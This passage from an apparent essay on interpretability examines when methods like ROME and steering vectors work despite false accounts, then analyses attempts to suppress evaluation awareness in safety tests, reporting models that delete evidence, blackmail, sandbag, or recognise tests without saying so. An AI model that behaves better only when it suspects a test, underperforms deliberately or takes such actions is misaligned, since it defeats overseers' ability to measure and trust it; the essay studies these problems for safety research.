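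For each prompt, Gao and colleagues compared the model's activation with and without an instruction to express a concept. The difference shows the direction in which that prompt's activation would naturally move. They then split an ordinary steering vector into parts parallel and perpendicular to this direction. When they removed the perpendicular part in Gemma-2B-IT, they had to steer harder before the concept appeared, but the text also stayed coherent at greater strengths. The perpendicular part therefore contributed to both the success of steering and its side effects. If steering only turned up one concept, that part should not have helped.

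They also tested whether prompts with similar natural directions respond similarly to the same vector. Across 100 concepts, the similarity of two prompts' directions had almost no correlation (−0.034) with how close the prompts were in the steering strength they needed. Gao and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same overall direction and still respond differently to the sideways push. The near-zero correlation could also come from noise, since the strength at which a judge model first detects a concept is an imprecise measure.

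Their result is compatible with the earlier finding that the geometry of the training activations predicts which behaviours are steerable. That finding concerns averages over whole datasets, and a vector's average effect can be predictable even when its effect on a particular prompt is hard to predict.

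## When a working method depends on a false account

A developer might use ROME believing that it overwrites facts, then learn that the old facts often survive elsewhere in the model. This discovery doesn't change how well ROME works. Whether she should do anything differently depends on what she relied on the belief for.

She could have relied on the false claim in four ways. To tell them apart, she can remove that claim, keep everything else she knows, including her test results, and check what no longer follows.

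- Suggesting the method: the account gave somebody the idea. Deleting the claim can't take the idea back, so all that remains is a historical question, whether anyone would have tried the method without it.
- Fixing the recipe: the account settles a detail, such as which layer to edit. If a step has no other justification once the claim is gone, she should vary that step and measure whether the results change.
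- Justifying an expectation of success: the account gives a reason to think that the method will work in cases like those already tested. After the deletion, she should check whether the test results support the same expectation by themselves.
- Licensing an untested use: the account is the reason for believing that the method will also do something nobody has checked. If nothing else supports that use after the deletion, it is a guess.

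John Cade's mistaken theory of mania led him to lithium, but doctors don't need the theory to prescribe it today. Depending on a false account only to discover a method is harmless. It is much riskier to rely on one for untested uses, because there are no results yet that could contradict it.

### Successful theories that were false

Philosophers of science have long argued about how much a theory's success depends on its truth. Scientific realists often say that the success of science would be a miracle if our best theories were not at least roughly true. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, replied with a list of a dozen theories that had succeeded even though their central terms referred to nothing real. They include the humoral theory of medicine, the phlogiston theory of chemistry, the caloric theory (on which heat is a fluid) and the theory that light travels through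 an ether. Fresnel's ether theory even implied that a bright spot should appear at the centre of a circular disc's shadow, and experiment confirmed it.

Laudan counts effective interventions as successes along with correct predictions, so his argument applies to methods too. A theory can also be right about what exists and still fail. Most eighteenth-century chemists gave up the atomic theory because it worked so badly, and the theory that continents move had little success for about thirty years. Similarly, a researcher can be right about which parts exist but have no working method, for example because she is wrong about how they interact.

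Success can still be evidence of truth despite the list of successful false theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a calculation in which only 1 theory in 50 is true, every true theory succeeds, and 5% of false theories also succeed. Out of 1,000 theories, 20 are true and succeed, while 49 of the 980 false ones succeed. Only 20 of the 69 successful theories are true, but success still raises a theory's chance of being true from 2% to 29%. So if true theories are rare, we should expect a long list of successful false ones even when success is a fairly good sign of truth.

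Laudan also chose his examples because they were successful and false. Moti Mizrahi drew 40 theories at random from a collection of 124 and found that scientists had abandoned only 15% of them and still accepted 72%. This shows that Laudan's list is unrepresentative, but it can't show that the accepted theories are true, which is the point in dispute.

### Which parts of a theory do the work

Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos gave a different reply in the 1990s. They accept that the old theories were false as a whole, but argue that their successes came from true parts that later theories kept. Kitcher separates the posits that do the explaining from those that merely seem necessary for the explanation to make sense. Psillos separates the claims that contributed to a success from those that did not. In his view, for instance, the caloric theory's predictions did not need the claim that heat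 is a material substance, because weaker assumptions were enough.

Peter Vickers later made the deletion more precise by asking whether a weaker claim implied by the false one would have been enough to make the same prediction. If someone says that the passengers in a lift are 50 kilograms over the limit when they are really 20 kilograms over, the statement is false but still leads to the correct prediction that the alarm will sound. That prediction requires only the weaker claim that the passengers are over the limit, which is true.

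Kyle Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, objects that this division is useful only if scientists can make it while they still hold the theory. He argues that they have been bad at this, because they treated parts that turned out to be false as indispensable. Maxwell insisted that energy travelling through space needs a material medium to hold it, but physicists later kept the electromagnetic field and dropped the medium. Lavoisier found it hard to conceive of heat without a special fluid. The biologist August Weismann argued that cells in different parts of the body must contain different hereditary material, since otherwise they could not differ, but nearly all of them carry the same genes and differ in which ones they use.

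Stanford later objected that defenders of the old theories rely on hindsight. They use today's science to decide both which parts were true and which parts produced the successes, so the two are almost bound to coincide. Psillos answers that we can often find the source of a success without using the later theory. For example, Newton's theory accounted for 531 arcseconds per century of the gradual turning of Mercury's orbit, and Einstein could credit this to Newton's law of attraction and the pull of the other planets without appealing to general relativity.

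Psillos's answer seems right about Mercury, but it doesn't remove the worry about theories that people still hold. Researchers who study language models are better placed than historians because they can rerun a method in conditions where the disputed claim is false. Hase and colleagues edited facts at layers where tracing had found little, and Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction in a layer with random weights. Both experiments showed, without a finished theory of the model, that a method's success didn't depend on a claim. But someone has to doubt a claim before testing it, and Maxwell, Lavoisier and Weismann were confident about theirs.

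### Sanitation under the miasma theory

British reformers in the 1840s cleaned up their cities because they believed a theory that was badly wrong. According to the miasma theory, decaying organic matter gives off vapours that cause cholera, typhus and other diseases in people who breathe them. The theory still led to useful measures. Nursing Clio's *Miasma Theory* (2025) notes that it led people to avoid stagnant water, clear filth from around their homes and build sewers.

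It also led to accurate predictions. William Farr, who was in charge of England's statistics on deaths, reasoned that the vapours would thin out with height above the river, so cholera should kill fewer people on higher ground. *Structural realism beyond physics* (Tulodziecki, 2016) reproduces the figures Farr compiled for London. Farr could nearly match them by dividing the death rate in the lowest districts by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6.

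| Height of the district above the Thames | Cholera deaths per 10,000 people | Farr's series |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 feet | 102 | 102 |
| 20–40 feet | 65 | 51 |
| 40–60 feet | 34 | 34 |
| 60–80 feet | 27 | 26 |
| 80–100 feet | 22 | 20 |
| 100 feet | 17 | 17 |

The health officer of Liverpool then found the same pattern there. But later epidemics did not follow it, and differences in water supply explain only part of why earlier ones did.

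Tulodziecki (2016), in *Against Selective Realism(s)*, uses a version of the deletion test to argue that this success depended on the false part of the theory. The predictions needed three claims: that decaying matter gives off something that causes disease, that this substance hangs in the air, and that it reaches people through the air. If we delete any of them, we no longer have a reason to expect fewer deaths on higher ground. The chemist Robert Angus Smith confirmed another prediction by shaking air samples with distilled water and measuring the organic matter that the water picked up. The differences in these amounts between districts of Manchester roughly matched the differences in death rates. That prediction is about the air, so it also depends on the claims about air. Tulodziecki concludes that the reply by Kitcher and Psillos fails in this case, even with Vickers's refinement.

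The argument is convincing for these predictions but less so for the practical rule, which depended less on the false claims than Farr's science did. To justify moving waste away from homes, reformers needed only the weaker claim that something in the waste makes people ill. That claim is true of cholera, which people usually catch from water contaminated by the faeces of the sick.

However, reformers did rely on the claim about air when they decided where the waste should go. A river seemed safe because it carried the filth away from people's houses. Within six years London abolished more than 30,000 cesspits and sent their contents into the Thames, which also supplied drinking water. *Eradicating the germs of pauperism*, a history of the sanitary movement, reports that discharging the sewage there aggravated the spread of cholera. Without the claim that the disease travels through air,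 reformers would have had no reason to think the river was safe.

A different set of sewers, also inspired by fear of bad air, probably did protect people. In 1858 the smell of the Thames became so strong that Parliament let the engineer Joseph Bazalgette build a new drainage system, which carried sewage to outfalls downstream. *Death and miasma in Victorian London* notes that the city's last cholera epidemic, in 1866, struck an area that the system did not yet protect. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* (Greenhalgh, 2021) reports that 93% of the dead were customers of one water company whose supply was contaminated. Because the area had both poor drainage and bad water, the outbreak can't show how much the new sewers alone would have helped. But it fits the explanation that keeping sewage out of drinking water was what mattered, something the miasma theory gave no special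 reason to do.

Belief in the theory also affected what evidence people collected. When cholera broke out in Soho in 1854, the physician John Snow traced the deaths to a water pump in Broad Street. The Board of Health investigated smells, ventilation, the weather and the cleanliness of houses, but did not ask which pump the victims had used. It reported that it saw no reason to believe Snow. Greenhalgh writes that removing the pump's handle quickly ended the outbreak, but *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* notes that cases were already falling by then. So the removal was weaker evidence for Snow's theory than the pattern of deaths. Reformers also had a motive to reject Snow's theory, since they had built the sewers that emptied into the river.

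The fate of Farr's other results illustrates Stanford's objection. When a cattle plague reached Britain in 1865, Farr used a law about the rise and fall of epidemics to correctly predict that it would peak early and then decline. Epidemiologists still use curves of this kind, but they gave up his law about height. Tulodziecki argues that Farr had no way of knowing which of the two laws would last, since both were precise and both had made successful new predictions. A case in which height and clean water did not occur together, such as a high district with a contaminated supply, might have distinguished them.

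### False, incomplete and idealised accounts

An account can be incomplete without being false. People can finish an incomplete account by adding to it, but to correct a false one, such as the miasma theory, they have to retract something. "Something in sewage causes cholera" is incomplete because it doesn't say what the cause is or how it spreads, and the discovery of the bacterium added to it. Anyone who believed that cholera spreads through vapours had to give up that belief.

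The same distinction applies to claims about ROME. Holmov and colleagues suggest that the hypothesis behind it, that MLP layers act as memories, may be incomplete, because retrieving a fact also involves attention. One could accept this and still believe that MLP layers store facts. It is a separate claim that an edit removes the old fact from the model, and that claim is false if the model can still produce the fact without relearning it.

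An incomplete account often becomes false through one extra assumption. For example, the claim that adding v makes the model more truthful leaves open what else v does. The extra assumption is that v changes only truthfulness, and there is usually no evidence for it.

Idealisations are deliberately false assumptions. Real gas molecules have size and attract each other, but physicists treat them as points that don't attract each other because the resulting law is simple and accurate at ordinary pressures. In *True Enough* (2017), the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such assumptions "felicitous falsehoods". She argues that they contribute to understanding because they highlight features that the real system shares with the simplified one, and the differences are negligible for the purpose at hand. A more accurate description can be less useful if its detail obscures the pattern.

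Steering has idealisations of this kind. A developer might assume that doubling α doubles a vector's effect on a word's score. Suppose the score rises by 1.0 at α = 1, by 1.9 at α = 2 and by 4 at α = 8. The assumption is nearly right at α = 2 but overestimates the effect by a factor of two at α = 8. She can keep using it for small values because she knows roughly how wrong it is and where the error grows.

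Whether a statement is an idealisation depends partly on how people use it. A modern traveller may use "foul-smelling water is dangerous" as a rough guide while knowing that clear water can carry cholera too. A Victorian reformer who thought that the smell itself was the danger would have trusted the clear water.

This limits how far Elgin's view can help someone who has believed a false account. They can't defend the account by calling it an idealisation after it fails. They would have to say which purposes it serves and show that the error doesn't matter for them. "ROME overwrites the fact" might pass as shorthand among people who only want a different answer to one question. But the difference between overwriting and outweighing matters to someone who promises to delete a fact, because a fact that is only outweighed is still in the model.

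### "ROME overwrites the stored fact"

The idea that models store facts in particular places helped researchers develop ROME, and they can still use the method even though the idea has failed. The idea also helped determine some of the method's details. Editing at the last token of the subject has held up in experiments, so that choice no longer depends on the idea for justification. Choosing a layer by tracing has held up less well, and a developer can replace it with a search over layers.

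The formula doesn't depend on the claim about overwriting, because it writes in the new answer regardless of what the layer held before. Even without that claim, this fact and the test results give good reason to expect a changed answer to "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" and to similar direct questions.

A claim that an edit erased information is not justified if the account of how the edit works is false. Suppose a company uses MEMIT to replace a customer's home address in a model, then tells the customer that the model no longer contains it. The only evidence is that the model now gives another address when asked. To conclude that the old address was deleted, the company has to assume that MEMIT overwrote it. In GPT-2 XL, the mask that Holmov and colleagues trained removed only 0.9% of the weights that MEMIT had edited, yet it made most of the old answers more probable than the new ones again.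 Those answers were well-known facts, and a model might store private addresses less firmly. But the company still can't assume that the address is gone, and would need to test whether it can be recovered.

Overwriting a fact doesn't by itself justify expecting related answers to change. If an edit changes the capital of France from Paris to Lyon, the model will also place the French parliament in Lyon only if it derives the parliament's location from its record of the capital. It may well have learned "the French parliament is in Paris" as a separate fact, which even a perfect overwrite of the first would leave untouched.

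Holmov and colleagues argue that edits fail to spread because they suppress the old knowledge without changing it. This can't be the full explanation, because putting a new fact in the prompt also leaves the stored knowledge unchanged, yet facts in the prompt spread better than edited ones. Whether the new fact is in a form the model can use in further steps probably matters more. A developer who only replaced "overwrites" with "suppresses" might therefore draw another wrong conclusion, that no method can make a new fact spread without erasing the old one.

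The corrected account suggests some new uses. If old facts survive an edit, someone who suspects that an attacker has tampered with a public model may be able to recover the original facts. Holmov and colleagues propose using their mask to reverse unwanted edits or to block new ones. This idea would have made little sense to anyone who thought the original facts were gone. It also needs testing against attackers who know about the mask.

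### "This vector is the honesty direction"

The name given to a steering vector can also imply a false account of how it works. Suppose a developer writes pairs of prompts, one asking for honest answers and one for dishonest answers, and subtracts the model's mean activation on the dishonest prompts from its mean on the honest ones to get a vector v. Adding v to the model's activations reduces the number of false answers on her test questions, and she starts calling it the honesty direction.

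Williams and colleagues distinguish a representation's vehicle, the internal state that carries information, from its content, which is what the information is about. On a map, a blue line is a vehicle and the river is its content. Calling v "the honesty direction" implies that the model itself uses v as a vehicle, that its content is honesty, and (because of "the") that no other direction does the same job. Her experiment supports only the claim that adding v changes the answers.

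Most of her work does not depend on the name. The idea that models represent honesty as a direction led her to collect the prompts, but she would have subtracted the activations, searched for a layer and chosen α in the same way without it. Her test results still give her reason to expect fewer false answers to similar questions.

She would be on weaker ground if she used the name to predict what v does elsewhere. Honesty means saying what one believes, whereas her test measured whether the answers were true. Perhaps v only makes the model favour whichever answer it already finds more probable, as the "correct answer" vector in Gemma seemed to do. Of 200 test questions, let the true answer be the more probable one for 160 and a popular misconception be more probable for the other 40:

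| | False answers without v | False answers with v |
|---|---|---|
| True answer more probable (160 questions) | 32 | 16 |
| Misconception more probable (40 questions) | 28 | 32 |
| All questions | 60 | 48 |

The total falls by a fifth, but the model now repeats more misconceptions. If most of the questions were about misconceptions, v would make the model's answers less true.

One could argue that "honesty" is still the right name for v, because v makes the model report its own best guess, and an honest person who believes a misconception will repeat it. This argument depends on whether a model's probabilities amount to beliefs. Williams and colleagues list it as an open question whether current models have the mental states that lying requires. The developer can test what v does without answering that question. She could instruct the model to give answers that it otherwise rates as improbable,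 and see whether v brings back the probable ones, including those that are wrong. If it does, "makes the model give its most probable answer" describes v better than "honesty" does, and she can use that description to identify which questions to worry about.

Using v to detect honesty depends more on the accuracy of its name than any other use does. She might use the dot product of v with the model's activations to measure how honest a reply is. But directions that change behaviour well are often poor detectors, and v may also respond to the wording of the instructions in her prompts. Her experiment also doesn't show that v would reduce misleading omissions, since every test question had a true or false answer. To test v as a detector, she would need replies that she knows from some other source to be dishonest, written in response to prompts unlike the ones she used to build it. If v identified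 them correctly, that test would be her basis for using the detector, whatever she called the vector.

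## When success cannot be checked directly

A developer can test an honesty vector on questions with known answers, but safety testers often have no comparable check. They put a model in a staged situation, such as one where it could delete evidence against itself, and count how often it misbehaves. If the model behaves well because it recognises the test, a low count is a poor guide to how it will behave with real users. Some testers therefore steer against evaluation awareness to find out what the model would do if it believed the situation was real.

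A steering vector against evaluation awareness works if the model behaves as it would in real use. Testers can't check this directly, the way they can check whether a coffee vector makes the model mention coffee, because they are using the vector to find out what that behaviour is.

The problem is growing. In its June 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Tests and real use also seemed largely distinguishable in the model's internal representations, although the effects on behaviour had so far been modest.

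### Claude Sonnet 4.5

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, describes an attempt to suppress the model's evaluation awareness by steering. The researchers chose 14 vectors that they suspected represented or supported it. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four were each the difference between the activations for two short texts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers steered against one vector at a time, at every token position.

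The main test used 100 honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to act unethically in ways that seem likely to go unnoticed. Other tests covered research sabotage and financial crime.

| Test | Unsteered responses that mention a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Older model, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0–5% for most vectors, 8–9% at most | about 11% |
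| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

On the honeypots, every vector significantly reduced talk of testing. Some left the rate of misaligned actions at zero, while the most effective raised it to 8–9%. The controls, ten random sparse autoencoder features of the same length as the chosen ones, reduced talk of testing by less and produced no misaligned actions. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness, but that it behaved at least about as well as its predecessors even under steering.

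If each vector had removed only the model's recognition of the test, they should all have produced the same rate of misaligned actions, apart from chance. Chance could easily account for a difference between 0% and 2%, since zero cases in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. It is a less likely explanation for the range across vectors, from 0% to 8–9%. So at least some of the vectors probably left recognition in place or changed something else as well, and the rates alone aren't enough to tell which.

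The choice of steering strength, α, adds to the uncertainty. The researchers tuned α to get the largest observable effect without badly degrading the text, and discarded garbled responses. This is a sensible way to look for an effect, but it gives a poor estimate of the effect's size. With a coffee vector, one can raise α until the text is about coffee, but there is no observable sign that a model has stopped recognising a test and is otherwise unchanged.

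### Three readings of one result

Suppose that steering makes a model stop mentioning tests and start misbehaving in 8% of scenarios. At least three things could have happened inside it:

| What the vector did | Why talk of testing fell | What the 8% measures |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the recognition | The model no longer treats the scenario as a test | Roughly how it would behave in real use |
| Removed only its expression | The model still recognises the test but doesn't write it down | How it behaves in a test when it doesn't discuss the test |
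| Disturbed something else | The vector also weakened the model's caution or its reasoning | Partly or wholly the damage that the vector did |

One of Anthropic's honeypot tests shows how hard it is to tell whether steering changed a model's behavior by suppressing its awareness of being tested or in some other way. In the scenario, the model has been sharing a company's proprietary techniques and gets a chance to delete the evidence. Unsteered, it refused emphatically and did not mention a test. When the researchers steered it away from "testing" and towards "conversation", it did its routine work and then deleted the files. They take this as a sign that unspoken awareness of the test may have contributed to the refusal. But the steered model also didn't reason about whether it should delete the files, which is unusual for unsteered misconduct in such scenarios. Anthropic suggests that the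 steering vector may have put the model into a mode where it takes every available action, or may have degraded its reasoning.

The company also considers whether its vectors might combine evaluation awareness with good conduct. It can't rule this out, but thinks it less likely because the contrasting texts don't refer to good or bad behaviour. However, a difference of means can pick up things the texts never mention.

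In a further analysis without steering, the researchers checked whether the activity of four of the features predicted the model's behaviour in 1,000 responses from an earlier version. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features distinguished misaligned responses from aligned ones slightly better than chance. This makes it more plausible that the features play some part in ordinary behaviour, but Anthropic stresses that they explain little of the variation.

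### Why silence is weak evidence

Testers usually judge whether steering has removed a model's recognition of tests by whether the model still talks about them, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. When asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, up from 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. Yet it spontaneously mentioned evaluation in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%.

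Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for the same gap in six open models. They built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that present a task as coming either from a real user or from an AI evaluator. In every model, this direction separated test questions from real conversations in at least one layer. But a prompt's score along the direction barely predicted whether the response mentioned testing. The correlations were below 0.19 at every layer, about the same as for random directions. There was little to predict, since at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness.

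Steering towards the evaluation side nonetheless made three of the four steered models talk about testing more, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. So steering with a vector can change how much a model talks about testing even where that talk doesn't track the model's position along the vector. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* describes the converse case, in which steering a model trained to behave differently in tests along a direction for recognising the context increased test behaviour without a proportional increase in talk about testing.

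### A direct push towards refusal

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tried to measure how much each route contributes. They studied QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and changed individual MLP neurons instead of adding a vector. They found the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences where the model wrote that it was being tested and the rest of its reasoning. They then held thousands of these neurons at their average activity in the rest of the reasoning. The model almost stopped mentioning tests. It also refused fewer harmful requests, even among responses that had never mentioned a test.

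Refusal could fall because the final answer no longer follows a passage about testing, because the model's internal recognition of testing is weaker, or because these neurons directly promote refusal and no longer do so. To isolate the third cause, the researchers repeated the intervention but preserved the part of each layer's output that lay along a refusal direction.

Suppose refusals fall from 60% to 40% under the plain intervention, but only to 50% when the refusal part is preserved. The intervention's direct effect on refusal then accounts for 10 of the 20 points. Feng and colleagues split the remaining drop according to whether the model had mentioned a test before the intervention. If responses that had mentioned one contributed 1 point and the others contributed 9, the loss of those mentions would explain at most 5% of the total drop, and weaker recognition of the test at most 45%.

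In the actual experiment, missing talk explained 4% to 10% of the fall, and the direct push explained 48% to 57%. Weaker recognition explained at most the remaining 39% to 47%, since other internal changes may account for some of that share. A tester who attributed the whole fall to lost awareness would apparently have overestimated its effect by a factor of about two.

Whether that is an overestimate depends on what the neurons normally do. If they activate because the model has recognised a test, their push towards refusal may be how recognition makes the model refuse, and it belongs in the total. If they respond to suspicious requests in general, it doesn't. Feng and colleagues say that the neurons integrate awareness and refusal, which is compatible with both possibilities. The tester can't use the percentages to answer their question until somebody has settled what the neurons represent.

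### A vector about bookshelves

Anthropic's random features were meant to rule out general disturbance. In 2026, a team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's method on GLM-5, an open-weight model, with a different kind of control. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary, describes the results second-hand. The team steered the model at all layers at once in a scenario where it could commit blackmail. Some steering vectors came from contrasts between evaluation and deployment, while the controls came from contrasts unrelated to testing, such as "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and the same sentence with "top".

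The bookshelf vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector designed to suppress evaluation awareness. Steering towards the bottom shelf usually led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to no blackmail and frequent statements that the scenario was an evaluation. The effects also did not rise steadily with steering strength, so testers who tried different values of α could draw different conclusions.

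The unrelated vectors were useful controls because they showed that an effect of this size doesn't require a vector about evaluation, though Smith infers that such vectors are unsuitable as a baseline. The relevant test is whether the intended vector stands out from many vectors made from unrelated contrasts. Anthropic's ten random features don't provide this test for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the researchers matched them in length to the chosen features. The four vectors from contrasting texts had various lengths and no controls made in the same way.

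The bookshelf result also doesn't show that evaluation awareness is irrelevant to blackmail. The vector changed how often GLM-5 said it was in an evaluation, so it may also have changed how often the model recognised that it was in one. But the texts used to produce a vector don't establish what the vector does. The team still believed that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real differences between behaviour in tests and in deployment, but wanted more work before anyone relied on them.

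Results from another open model, Kimi-K2.5, support the same conclusion. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tested four contrasts copied from Claude system cards and found that only the contrast between fiction and reality carried over, and it changed harmfulness along with awareness. A new vector could raise or lower awareness, but it reduced harm at every strength. If awareness were the only thing restraining the model, and the vector changed only awareness, lowering awareness should have increased harm.

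Larger models may also be harder to steer. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* tried to steer models of different sizes into giving a wrong answer to a factual question, as a stand-in for making them believe that a test is real. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer.

### Models whose behaviour is known in advance

Researchers can check the method on a model whose deployment behaviour they have chosen themselves. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) built such a model in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*. They trained it on documents stating that it uses type hints (Python labels for the kind of data a variable holds) during evaluation but not in deployment, and on others stating that a particular cue always means it is in a test. They then trained it further, rewarding type hints in evaluation settings.

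This time success could be checked, because successful steering should make the model write type hints as it does in deployment. The steering vector did this even when the cue was present. The researchers built the vector from the model before its extra training, so the new habit can't have entered the vector through the examples used to make it.

This is the best evidence that such steering can work, but its design limits how far the result extends. Because type hints have nothing to do with ethics, a vector that lowered both test recognition and moral caution would pass the type-hint test and still give misleading results in a blackmail scenario. The training also gave the model an explicit rule linking evaluation to a habit, and a model that learned to recognise tests by itself may have no such rule. Anthropic suggests, for instance, that recognising a test might simply remind Claude of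 its ethical principles.

Donnelly and colleagues came closer to the natural case. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it classifies a prompt as an evaluation, but not to discuss this in its reasoning. The trained model responds to many of the test-like features that the original model mentions unprompted, such as a multiple-choice format. They then steered the trained model with Hua and colleagues' vector. In a separate test, they only told it that it was not being evaluated. The table shows the percentage of answers with the sign.

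| Test | No intervention | Steered towards deployment | Told it is not an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 99.7 | 90.6 | 0.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 99.9 | 79.1 | 0.5 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 63.2 | 37.9 | 0.9 |
| SG-Bench (disguised harmful requests) | 19.8 | 6.8 | 0.4 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The vector cut the odds of a sign roughly thirtyfold on both harmful requests and general knowledge, though it seems to work on the first and fail on the second. The odds fell from about 0.053 to 0.002 on HarmBench and from about 332 to 1 to about 10 to 1 on MMLU. On BBH, however, they fell only about threefold. Steering that almost eliminates a weak suspicion can thus leave near-certain recognition mostly intact. Testers most need steering when recognition is near certain, as with the research sabotage prompts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 always called a test.

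Telling the model outright that it was being evaluated worked much better, but the researchers had trained this model to follow a rule about evaluation, and a model in ordinary use might not believe the statement. Even for this model, the sign does not help with scenarios like Anthropic's honeypots. It appeared in only 0.4% of answers on a set that tests models as agents with opportunities for misconduct, when the prompt said that this was an evaluation.

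A reliable internal detector would let testers confirm that steering had removed recognition. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a later Anthropic system card describing an attempt to do this with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Donnelly and colleagues tested such an oracle against their sign. Given one answer with the sign and one without, the oracle's best version told them apart correctly 63% of the time in the median benchmark (guessing would give 50%). The best of the other methods reached 72%. The direction from Hua and colleagues reached 49%, although it could steer the model.

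### A null result at a gentle dose

Researchers can also check sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, because they can measure how well the model does when it tries. In June 2026 an independent researcher tested whether a direction for evaluation awareness controls sandbagging in Llama 3.1 8B. The researcher set the success criteria in advance and compared the direction with 24 random directions of the same length.

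The direction distinguished prompts framed as tests from prompts framed as real use fairly well. Given one of each, in wordings not used to build the direction, it ranked them correctly about 81% of the time. It was largely ineffective for steering, however. Changing the steering coefficient α from −2 to 2 changed accuracy on 300 questions by 1.77 percentage points, which was below the required 5 points and not significantly different from the changes under random directions (p = 0.20). At a later layer, accuracy changed by 11.3 points, but this was the opposite of the intended effect and no larger than the changes under random vectors.

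The researcher concedes that the steering may have been too weak. Even at the largest α, the model's predictions on harmless prompts hardly changed, so stronger steering might have had an effect without making the text incoherent. The experiment therefore can't establish whether the sandbagging didn't depend on recognising a test or the model still recognised the test despite the steering. The model was also prompted to sandbag, so it may not have needed to recognise a test to underperform.

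*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar null result. Suppressing evaluation awareness did not raise the measured rate of self-preservation in either of two models, which the paper takes as evidence that sandbagging had not distorted its measurements. But in one of them, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, words related to awareness appeared in only 0.8% of unsteered responses. With so few to suppress, the researchers had little sign that the steering had affected the model's recognition that it was being evaluated. Steering toward awareness lowered the self-preservation rate from 56.7% to 39.9%, which suggests that awareness can affect it, but not that the suppression removed awareness.

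### What calling it a success assumes

Testers want to know how often a model would misbehave in real use, but they measure how often it misbehaves in a test while being steered. The two rates will match if steering stops the model from recognising the test and affects its behaviour in no other way. They could also match by luck, if errors cancel out. Since nobody can compare the two rates, anyone who reports the steered rate as an estimate of the real-use rate is relying on a claim about what the steering vector does inside the model.

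If S is 8%, the steering may have had no side effects and D may also be 8%, or D may be zero and the vector may have caused every misaligned action. If S is zero, the model may be safe, or it may still have recognised the test. Testers also can't take worse behaviour as evidence that the steering worked. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the size and direction of the change depended on the model and the task.

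A developer who edits a fact can see that the model now answers "Rome", even if her explanation of the edit is false. But if she is wrong about what an evaluation-awareness vector does, she is also wrong about whether it worked.

She needs to show only that the vector affects the model's behavior solely through its recognition of the test, a requirement that resembles Woodward's condition on an intervention. This is much less than a full mechanistic explanation, and she could support it without tracing any attention heads. For example, she could show that vectors built in very different ways give the same rate, that unrelated vectors of the same length don't, and that the model keeps its general abilities. Agreement between the vectors would not prove the claim, because different vectors can act through the same unintended route. In the published results, the vectors don't yet agree.

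Relying on a track record does not entirely avoid claims about mechanism. If steering recovered the known deployment behaviour of 19 out of 20 specially trained models, one could reasonably expect it to work on another model of the same kind. Extending that expectation to a commercial model requires assuming that recognising a test influences its behaviour in a similar way. This assumption is a claim about the model's internals, though success across a wide enough variety of trained models could perhaps make it plausible.

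Testers also assume that the model doesn't notice the steering. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that models trained to detect steering caught up to 95.5% of steering vectors for concepts they hadn't seen in training, with no false alarms. The training didn't make them better at resisting the vectors, but a model that noticed the steering would have another reason to conclude that it was being tested.

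Even D is less well defined than it looks, because a model can believe it is in any of several kinds of test. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* steered Qwen3.6-27B towards the idea that a program, not a person, would grade its answers, and the model's alignment got worse. Removing that belief might therefore improve behaviour, while removing the belief that it is in a safety test might worsen it. A vector for "evaluation" in general could have both effects, so testers have to decide which belief they want to remove before they can ask whether they have removed it.

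Another approach is to make the test so realistic that the model doesn't recognise it as a test. In one set of coding scenarios, four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, did little better than chance when asked to tell the tests from real coding sessions. This approach also requires assuming that a model that can't tell them apart when asked isn't acting on a suspicion it doesn't report. But because the testers don't change the activations, they don't have to separate the model's behaviour from the effects of a steering vector.

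## Whether results can replace understanding

Outside safety testing, a developer usually doesn't need a theory of how the model works to check whether an intervention succeeded. Some researchers have concluded that all interpretability research should revolve around such checks. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) is the fullest statement of this view. In it, the company's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would instead use whatever methods made measurable progress on safety problems, with or without a mechanistic explanation.

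### The case for judging by results

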